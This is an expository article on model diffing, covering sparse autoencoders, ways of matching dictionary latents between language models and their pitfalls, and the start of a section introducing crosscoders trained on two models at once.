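# Crosscoders and other sparse dictionaries for comparing features between models

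## Why the insides of two networks are hard to compare

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ internally, most often one language model before and after further training. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so a reviewer can read only those. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and gives a similar motive, that an auditor who has examined one model would like to examine only what is new in the next. The paper introduces the crosscoder, a dictionary of internal directions trained on two models at once.

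Comparing two models' outputs is not enough to tell whether their internals are alike. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that if two models give different outputs, their internals must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Models with matching outputs may or may not have similar internals.

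### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP block, a small network that works on each token separately. Each block takes its input through a linear map from a running vector called the residual stream, then adds its result back to the stream. At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. It has hundreds of entries in small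 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, another linear map turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Many of the comparisons in later sections use the residual stream at one layer, often the middle one, of a base model and its chat-tuned version. A base model has only been pre-trained, to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because documents often do. Developers make a chat-tuned model by training the base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Google published its small model Gemma 2 2B in both forms, which makes it convenient for such comparisons, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They expect the differences to be limited, since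 fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pre-training. In several earlier studies, researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what the base model could already do, but Minder and colleagues regard the evidence as inconclusive.

### Why neuron 5 need not correspond to neuron 5

Comparing two models coordinate by coordinate fails, and a small example shows why. Suppose model A has a layer with two neurons, where French text produces the activation (5, 0) and computer code produces (0, 5). The next layer computes a single number, twice the first neuron plus the second, so it gets 10 for French and 5 for code.

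We can build a model B by rotating the axes of this layer through about 53 degrees (cosine 0.6, sine 0.8). French becomes (3, 4) and code becomes (−4, 3). If we rotate the next layer's weights in the same way, (2, 1) becomes (0.4, 2.2). B then computes 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10 for French and 0.4 × (−4) + 2.2 × 3 = 5 for code. A and B give the same output for every input, but A has a neuron for French, while both of B's neurons respond to both French and code.

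The algebra is short. Write the activations as a matrix $X$, with one row per input, and the next layer's weights as $W$. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that for any invertible matrix $M$

$$ (XM)(M^{-1}W) = XW, $$

so the network can use $XM$ in place of $X$ and behave identically. A rotation is one choice of $M$. Inside an MLP block, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, a rotation would generally change the output, but even there one can shuffle the order of the neurons freely.

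Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether this holds for a full, real transformer in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They simplified the model's normalization step so that it treats all directions alike, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss rose on average, but by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

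The same study also found evidence that the axes are not entirely arbitrary. In a typical layer of its model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, whereas arbitrary axes should spread large values over many coordinates. After ruling out other causes, the study provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates for each weight separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why this matters. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam arrives at a different one. Individual coordinates can therefore be special, but this is little help in matching two models, because nothing obvious makes the special coordinates land in the same places in different training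 runs.

A base model and its chat-tuned version are easier to compare because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two begin with the same axes. Comparison is hardest between models that were trained from different random starts or have layers of different widths, where a neuron in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

### What a similarity score leaves out

One response is to compare whole layers in a way that ignores the choice of axes. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) notes that different networks lack any neuron-to-neuron alignment, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) doesn't need one. Given both models' activations on the same inputs, CCA finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, uncorrelated with the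 first, and so on until it has $p$ pairs, where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer. The usual score is the mean of their correlations, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$. For the rotated copy above it is exactly 1, as it should be. But a score of 0.9 could mean that every pair correlates at 0.9, or that nine pairs in ten correlate perfectly and the tenth not at all, and it doesn't identify a concept that one model has and the other lacks. The underlying directions don't identify one either, since they are whatever mixtures of neurons correlate best. Kornblith and colleagues also showed that any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps, as CCA's is, becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs lie close together in each model. It identifies corresponding layers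 in separately trained networks more reliably, but it still reduces the comparison to one number. Model stitching, which feeds one model's activations into another through a translation layer, also evaluates the representation as a whole.

### Superposition

Comparing concepts requires finding them first, and single neurons are poor candidates even within one model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rotation could produce such a mixture, as it did in model B. Another possible cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a concept or property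 that the model represents, such as "this text is French".

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, a single number that the first feature pushes up and the second pushes down. If both are rare, they almost never occur together, so a reader that takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is nearly always right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the features become rarer, a reader with a cut-off at zero recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas any purely linear reader misses at least half. The methods below therefore need a nonlinear step and depend on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present on any one input.

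### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It has a large number of units, called latents, usually many more than the activation vector $x$ has entries. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$ f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i . $$

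ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent $i$ has an activation $f_i$, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction $d_i$, its decoder vector. The set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, training minimizes

$$ \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i , $$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which charges for the total activation at a price $\lambda$. They hold the decoder vectors at length 1. Otherwise longer decoder vectors and smaller activations would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

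Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional layer contains $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, with no bias. The activation to rebuild is (2.3, 1.5), and the encoder sets latent 1 to 1, latent 3 to 2 and the others to 0. Then

$$ \hat{x} = 1\cdot(1, 0) + 2\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2,\ 1.6). $$

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, so the loss is 0.32. Latents 1 and 2 would reconstruct the same vector exactly with activations of 2.3 and 1.5, but the loss would be 0.38. Because of the penalty, the set of latents with the lowest loss may not be the one that reconstructs the activation most accurately.

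The sparsity penalty also shrinks the activations. For a single latent whose true strength is $a$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum lies at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error and a small term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

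TopK is inflexible because it gives a blank line and a dense legal sentence the same number of latents, $k$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. Suppose $k = 2$, one input has activations of 5, 4 and 3, and another has 2, 0.3 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.3 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps all three from the first and only 2 from the second. In the paper's trained autoencoder, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. After training there may be no batch, so BatchTopK instead uses a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each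 of several batches.

### A latent is a candidate for a feature

Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, uses "feature" for both a concept in the model and a unit in the dictionary, but comparing models requires distinguishing them. A feature is something the model is supposed to represent, whether or not any method has found it. A latent is a dictionary unit produced by training, and whether it corresponds to a feature is an empirical question. Shi and colleagues list ways this correspondence can fail, such as when one feature is split across several latents. If a dictionary for model A splits "French" into French news and French poetry while a dictionary for model B does not, counting unmatched latents will show a difference even though the models may be the same.

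Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correspondence. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues mention, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each, but it would reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are made of features in any fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

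### How researchers score a dictionary and its latents

Sparsity goes by the name L0, the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction. It compares the autoencoder's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$ 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}. $$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The two figures should be read together, because more active latents make reconstruction easier.

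A reconstruction can be close in this sense and still lose information the model uses. Researchers therefore replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measure how much its next-token probabilities change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, where $P$ holds the original probabilities and $Q$ the new ones. It is zero when they agree. If the original model gives two tokens 50 percent each and the altered one gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.51. Gao and colleagues also express the effect in terms of pre-training compute. With their autoencoder of 16 million latents spliced into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

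The common test for single latents is automated explanation. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to pick out which of a set of new snippets activate the latent, and the detection score reflects how often it is right. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" did well on an earlier automated score. A detection test would have the same weakness if its inactive snippets were random text, since few of them would contain "stop".

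In steering, the experimenter adds a latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Shi and colleagues treat steering results and descriptions of latents as evidence of different strength, because the network may not use a direction that is easy to describe. They also report a 2026 experiment that weakens both kinds of evidence. In it, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

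## Matching the latents of separately trained dictionaries, 2023 to 2025

When two models each have a dictionary, the simplest way to compare them is to look for latents that respond to the same text. Bricken and colleagues did this for two one-layer language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and later studies follow roughly the same steps. A researcher trains a separate SAE on each model, runs both models over the same text and records every latent's activation on every token. This gives each latent a list of numbers, mostly zeros, and the researcher correlates every list from model A with every list from model B. The calculation doesn't use the models' coordinates, so it doesn't matter that their axes differ. However, both models must split text into the same tokens, or the lists won't line up.

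The researcher must still decide which latents to pair. Suppose A and B have two latents each, with these correlations:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If we give each latent of A its best partner, both get $b_1$, and nothing matches $b_2$. A one-to-one assignment gives each latent a different partner, chosen to maximize the total correlation. Here it pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other assignment. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently even for thousands of latents. Under either rule, a latent of A gets a partner even if B has nothing like it, so we learn little from a pairing until we know how good it is and how good a meaningless one would be.

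### Pythia against Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used best partners to compare two different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and no attention blocks, and carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state. Both models learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and share a tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model, then recorded activations on 1 million tokens of web text. They scored latent $i$ of Pythia by its maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC) with Mamba:

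$$ \rho_i^{p \to m} = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^p - \mu_i^p)(v_j^m - \mu_j^m)\big]}{\sigma_i^p\,\sigma_j^m}. $$

Here $v$ is a latent's activation on a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over all the tokens. The index $j$ runs over all 589,824 latents in the 24 Mamba dictionaries.

The average score was 0.74, and more than 30 percent of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba that scored above 0.95. For comparison, Wang and colleagues correlated single neurons of Pythia and Mamba as a lower baseline and found almost no similarity. Matching Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave an upper bound of 0.76 on average, and matching two sets of SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia gave a higher one of 0.81.

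Even with no difference between the models, the average is 0.19 short of a perfect score. A new model seed lowers it by another 0.05, and a new architecture by 0.02 more. These differences aren't strictly additive, but most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 seems to come from the dictionaries. The 0.02 drop may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match.

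Wang and colleagues also compared the models latent by latent, subtracting each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90 percent of latents, and close to zero for more than 60 percent. A latent from layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which has twice as many layers, so matched latents were at similar relative depths. Accidental matches would not be expected to show this pattern. A repeat with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, gave similar but slightly lower scores.

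A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two models share a sophisticated concept. When Wang and colleagues inspected pairs by hand, those with correlations near 1 were mostly latents for a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, since two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which passages activate them most. Partners with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. In ratings by GPT-4o, simpler latents also tended to have better matches.

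### The geometry of matched latents

Two dictionaries could contain latents for the same words but arrange their decoder vectors differently. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore paired latents by activation correlation, as before, and then tested whether the paired decoder vectors have similar relations to one another in both models.

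Before the second step, Lan and colleagues dropped latents that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens did not overlap, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20 percent of pairs remained. They put the decoder vectors from these pairs into two matrices, with matched latents in the same row, and computed two scores that do not depend on how the axes are oriented. SVCCA discards the directions in which each matrix varies little and then applies canonical correlation analysis. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each dictionary, then correlates the rankings of those distances. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and recomputed both scores.

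The matched pairs scored far higher than the shuffled ones in nearly every comparison, except those involving the models' first layers. SVCCA was 0.70 for layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. For Gemma 1 2B and its chat-tuned version, it was 0.84 against 0.008. For a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 0.3. Middle layers generally scored highest in these comparisons and in one between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

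These results show that the pairing isn't arbitrary, but beating a shuffled baseline is a weak test. RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores, at 0.195 for the two Gemma 2 models and 0.25 for the Gemma 1 pair, so the distances between individual latents agree only loosely. The scores also cover only the latents left after filtering, about half in the Gemma 1 comparison and 7 percent in the Llama one. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing the latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

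Lan and colleagues then looked at groups of latents with related meanings. Between the Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled, and 228 latents for time scored 0.59, against 0.05. The shuffled score is higher for the smaller group because canonical correlation can fit a few points too easily, a milder form of the problem Kornblith and colleagues identified for wide layers. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the group for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

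### Matching without any text

If two dictionaries describe spaces with the same axes, one can skip the text and compare the weights. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for neighboring layers of a single model, Gemma 2 2B, whose layers share one residual stream. They looked for the reordering $\pi$ of one dictionary that brings its decoder vectors closest to those of the other,

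$$ \min_\pi \sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \big\rVert^2, $$

and added the corresponding terms for the encoder. This is again a one-to-one assignment.

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection in which each latent stays at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. Activations and thresholds grow with depth, but the decoder vectors don't. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's threshold and divided the encoder weights by it, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) with a threshold of 5 becomes (3, 4), so its length reflects how large the activations are at that layer. This "folding" improved the matches, according to a language model that compared the latents' descriptions. In the earliest layers, the model judged almost no matched pairs to have the same meaning. From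 about layer 10 onward, the share rose, and a latent's meaning tended to last for around five layers.

The same calculation could compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, but not two models trained from different random starts, because their axes are unrelated.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Latent 500 at one layer therefore began training with the same direction as latent 500 at the next, and some of that similarity may have survived training. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues likely depend on this. I would also be cautious about Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma 2 9B with its chat-tuned version, which appears to use Gemma Scope dictionaries for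 both models.

### Running one dictionary on both models

An even simpler test for fine-tuned models needs only one SAE. A researcher trains it on the base model and checks how well it reconstructs the chat-tuned model's activations. In a 2024 post, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs usually pass this test. Lan and colleagues consider their own results for base and chat-tuned Gemma models consistent with that finding.

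Successful transfer is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's directions in use. Using one SAE for both models also avoids any disagreement between dictionaries. But transfer is a weak test for new features, because reconstruction scores average over all tokens. Suppose the chat-tuned model has a new feature that is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for half the variance there. If the base model's SAE misses it, the fraction of variance explained falls by only about 0.0005. A feature that is important for refusals, for example, could be missing from the dictionary without visibly changing the score.

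### How good a match can chance produce?

Rare latents can match by accident. For two latents that are either on or off, and seldom on, the correlation is very nearly

$$ r \approx \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}, $$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the tokens on which each is active and $n_{AB}$ counts the tokens on which both are. Take two unrelated latents that are each active on 5 of 1 million tokens. If they coincide on a single token, the correlation is 1/5, or 0.2.

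Two unrelated latents that each fire on 5 of 1,000,000 tokens have about a 1 in 40,000 chance (5 × 5 / 1,000,000) of firing on the same token, which would give them a correlation of about 0.2. But the matching procedure keeps the best of many candidates. If a dictionary contained 24,576 latents this rare, the chance that at least one of them coincided with a given latent would be about 46 percent. With all 589,824 candidates from Mamba's layers, a coincidence would be nearly certain. Two coincidences, for a correlation of 0.4, would remain very unlikely even then. So for latents this rare, we should expect a best correlation of about 0.2 from noise, which is roughly where Wang and colleagues found that matches stopped being interpretable.

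Real activations vary in strength, which can make an accidental match look much better. Suppose each latent has an activation of 10 on one token and 1 on four others. If the latents share only their strong token, the correlation is 100/104, or about 0.96. Accidental matches are also more likely when latents fire in the same parts of the text. If both latents' five active tokens fall within the same 1,000-token document, they have a 2.5 percent chance of sharing at least one, a thousand times higher than before.

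Short samples make all of this worse. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for most of their Gemma comparisons. If two latents are each active on 2 of those tokens and share one by chance, their correlation is 0.5. Among 16,384 equally rare candidates, the chance that at least one matches a given latent this way is about 95 percent. Requiring the two latents to share a token among their five strongest wouldn't exclude such a pair, since the shared token would usually be on both lists. Their second step, which compares decoder vectors using SVCCA, offers some protection. The pairing doesn't use those vectors, so if most pairs were accidental, the SVCCA score should have been close to its shuffled value. A direct safeguard would be to choose partners on one body of text and measure the correlation on another, where most accidental matches would disappear.

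### Matches that come from the text

A reproducible match between latents can still reveal little about what the models learned. Both models read the same tokens, and an SAE can find some structure in any network that gives different tokens different vectors. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. These latents tended to respond to single tokens rather than abstract concepts. Single-token latents also matched best between Pythia and Mamba, so some of the highest correlations between those models might have appeared even if neither had been trained.

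As a control, Lan and colleagues randomized the weights of Pythia-70M, apart from the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the result. When they compared these with SAEs from the trained model, the SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1 percent of pairs survived filtering. The low scores support the geometric similarity found between matched latents from trained models. The share of surviving pairs is less informative, because even between trained models only 2 to 4 percent survived when Lan and colleagues used SAEs they had trained themselves, on 100 million tokens.

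The control doesn't show how much of a correlation like the 0.74 average reported by Wang and colleagues comes from the text. Their lower baseline, neurons in trained models, measures how badly the wrong units match. Measuring the text's contribution would require computing the same score with a randomly initialized network on one side.

### One model, two dictionaries

An unmatched latent is hard to interpret because it may correspond to a feature that the other model lacks or to one that the other SAE missed. Paulo and Belrose separated these possibilities by training two SAEs on the same model, Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, used the TopK rule, and were trained on the output of the sixth MLP block, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

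Since both dictionaries describe the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare their weights directly. They computed one assignment from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as recovered if both assignments gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42 percent of latents were recovered. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

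Most of the result does not depend on the 0.7 cutoff, because the similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of "orphans" whose assigned partners had little to do with them. Pairing each latent with its most similar partner, even if other latents shared it, gave nearly the same numbers as one-to-one assignment, so the one-to-one constraint did not cause the orphans' poor matches.

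Some orphans were easy to interpret, although on average they had less accurate descriptions than recovered latents. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The partner assigned to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the two vectors had a similarity of about 0.1. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Across nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

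The amount of disagreement depended on how Paulo and Belrose built the dictionaries:

- **Dictionary size.** More latents meant a smaller share recovered.
- **Active latents.** Raising $k$ in the TopK rule also lowered the share.
- **Training time.** Longer training raised it.
- **Sparsity rule.** On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2 with smaller L1 dictionaries.

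This helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty, got an average of 0.81 when they retrained their SAEs. Their measure was also more forgiving, because two latents can be active on nearly the same tokens even if their weights differ, and an average of 0.81 can include many latents with poor partners.

### Splitting and absorption

Some disagreement arises because a model's activations allow more than one reasonable dictionary. In feature splitting, for example, a larger dictionary has several latents where a smaller one has a single latent, as in the earlier example of French news and French poetry. Suppose A's single French latent is active on 100 tokens, B's news latent on 60 of them and B's poetry latent on the other 40. By the formula above, A's latent correlates at 0.77 with the news latent and 0.63 with the poetry latent. A one-to-one assignment can pair A's latent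 with only one of them, and pairing it with the news latent leaves the poetry latent with an unrelated partner.

Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose take an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a dictionary has a general latent for words starting with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent can be inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L, because the specific latent also encodes the first letter.

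The sparsity penalty encourages dictionaries to merge features that occur together. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model's activation on "lion" is their sum. Two separate latents reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and takes one place instead of two under TopK. If dictionary A keeps the directions separate and dictionary B merges them, the two "lion" latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, barely above the cutoff that Paulo and Belrose used. A slightly larger contribution from "starts with L" would push the similarity below the cutoff and make the latents orphans, even though both dictionaries describe the same model correctly.

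Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason their SAEs learned different latents from different seeds. Longer training increases absorption, but it also increased agreement between the SAEs. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was not designed for SAEs on MLP outputs. They think the SAEs differ because the training loss has many local optima and the starting weights determine which one an SAE reaches.

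### Does better training bring agreement?

One response to these findings is that better-trained dictionaries would converge. The effect of training time supports this, and so do some of the results of Lan and colleagues. When they trained two SAEs per layer of Pythia-70M with different seeds, on just 100 million tokens, the same-layer SVCCA averaged 0.376. For two SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of simple children's stories, it was 0.94, and matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. However, that model is much simpler and its SAEs used an L1 penalty, so the training budget was not the only difference.

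Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data more systematically. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same test as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: recovered | L1: same partner | L1: recovered |
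|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder assignments agree, and "recovered" means that both similarities also exceed 0.7. More data clearly helps. Over the same range, reconstruction was already close to the reference, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the individual latents are reproducible. Latents can also agree on a partner but respond to different things. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the smaller run's latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

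The experiment changed the data but not the seed, so it doesn't show how closely two independent, well-trained dictionaries would agree. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same weights. If they did, independent runs would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two separately trained dictionaries converge to the same directions as the amount of data grows, provided that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. More data cannot guarantee either condition. The local optima that Paulo and Belrose describe would violate the first, and the second fails whenever two ways of dividing up a concept have equal loss. Paulo and Belrose also find that larger dictionaries agree less, which is another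 reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem.

The disagreement may matter less than the percentages make it seem. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. On this account, two SAEs learn the same subspace but different axes within it, much like the rotated networks in the previous section. A latent without a match would then not be evidence that the other model lacks the information, because several of the other dictionary's latents could represent it together.

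### Retraining on the same model as a baseline

At 42 percent agreement, about 19,000 of the 32,768 latents in one Pythia dictionary have no counterpart in the other. If the second dictionary had been trained on a fine-tuned copy of Pythia, those latents could have been mistaken for features that fine-tuning removed. A comparison between models therefore needs a second dictionary for at least one of them, trained from a new seed with everything else unchanged. Dictionary size, sparsity rule, training data and matching rule all affect agreement, so a baseline from another study is not a substitute.

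Suppose that retraining on the same model recovers 42 percent of latents and a comparison with another model recovers 37 percent. Only the 5-percentage-point gap, or about 1,600 latents, is then evidence that the models differ, not the full 63 percent without a partner. Even this figure is uncertain without several seeds to measure how much the baseline varies.

The subtraction also doesn't identify which latents account for the difference. To find them, one could train several dictionaries on each model and look for latents that recur in all of A's dictionaries and in none of B's. But this filter could easily discard a rare feature that fine-tuning introduced, since in Paulo and Belrose's experiment the latents that appeared with every seed tended to be those that fire most often, and the rarest were the least reproducible. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once,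 so its latents don't need to be matched afterward, although its results can still depend on the seed.

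## One dictionary trained on two models: the crosscoder of 2024

Chris Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which posed the problem of model diffing in 2018, and co-authored the 2024 note that introduced the crosscoder. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post based on conversations with him, suggests that an overseer could compare a model with its earlier versions and track how its high-level concepts change during training. This comparison needs one list of concepts that covers both versions.

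### Dictionaries that span several layers

The first dictionaries of this kind covered several layers of one model. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, pooled the activations from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, and learned one dictionary for all of them. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer, so one can track how strongly it responds from layer to layer. One latent responded to every sense of the word "left" at the input, mostly to the verb, as in "he left the house", by layer 2, and only to the verb by layer 4. A simple classifier that used only this latent's activation at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

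This approach requires concepts to keep the same direction from layer to layer. The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues introduced drops that requirement. It treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs at each layer. When they trained one on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and gradually weaker in the layers before and after it. The latents' directions were more stable than chance would predict, but they changed substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. A dictionary with fixed directions would need several latents to describe such a feature.

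Separate SAEs also duplicate features that persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that last through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three. SAEs trained layer by layer would need 13 latents for this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. A crosscoder matches features across layers during training. In principle, one could instead train separate SAEs and then group latents that are active on the same inputs, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that randomness in SAE training makes this difficult.

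The grouping takes extra computation. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder for the 18-layer model reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. But in large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

### Two encoders, one activation, two decoders

To compare two models, we replace the layers with models. We run models A and B on the same text, and call their activations on one token $x^A$ and $x^B$. These vectors can have different lengths. For each latent $i$, the crosscoder has two encoder vectors, $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$, and adds their contributions to get a single activation:

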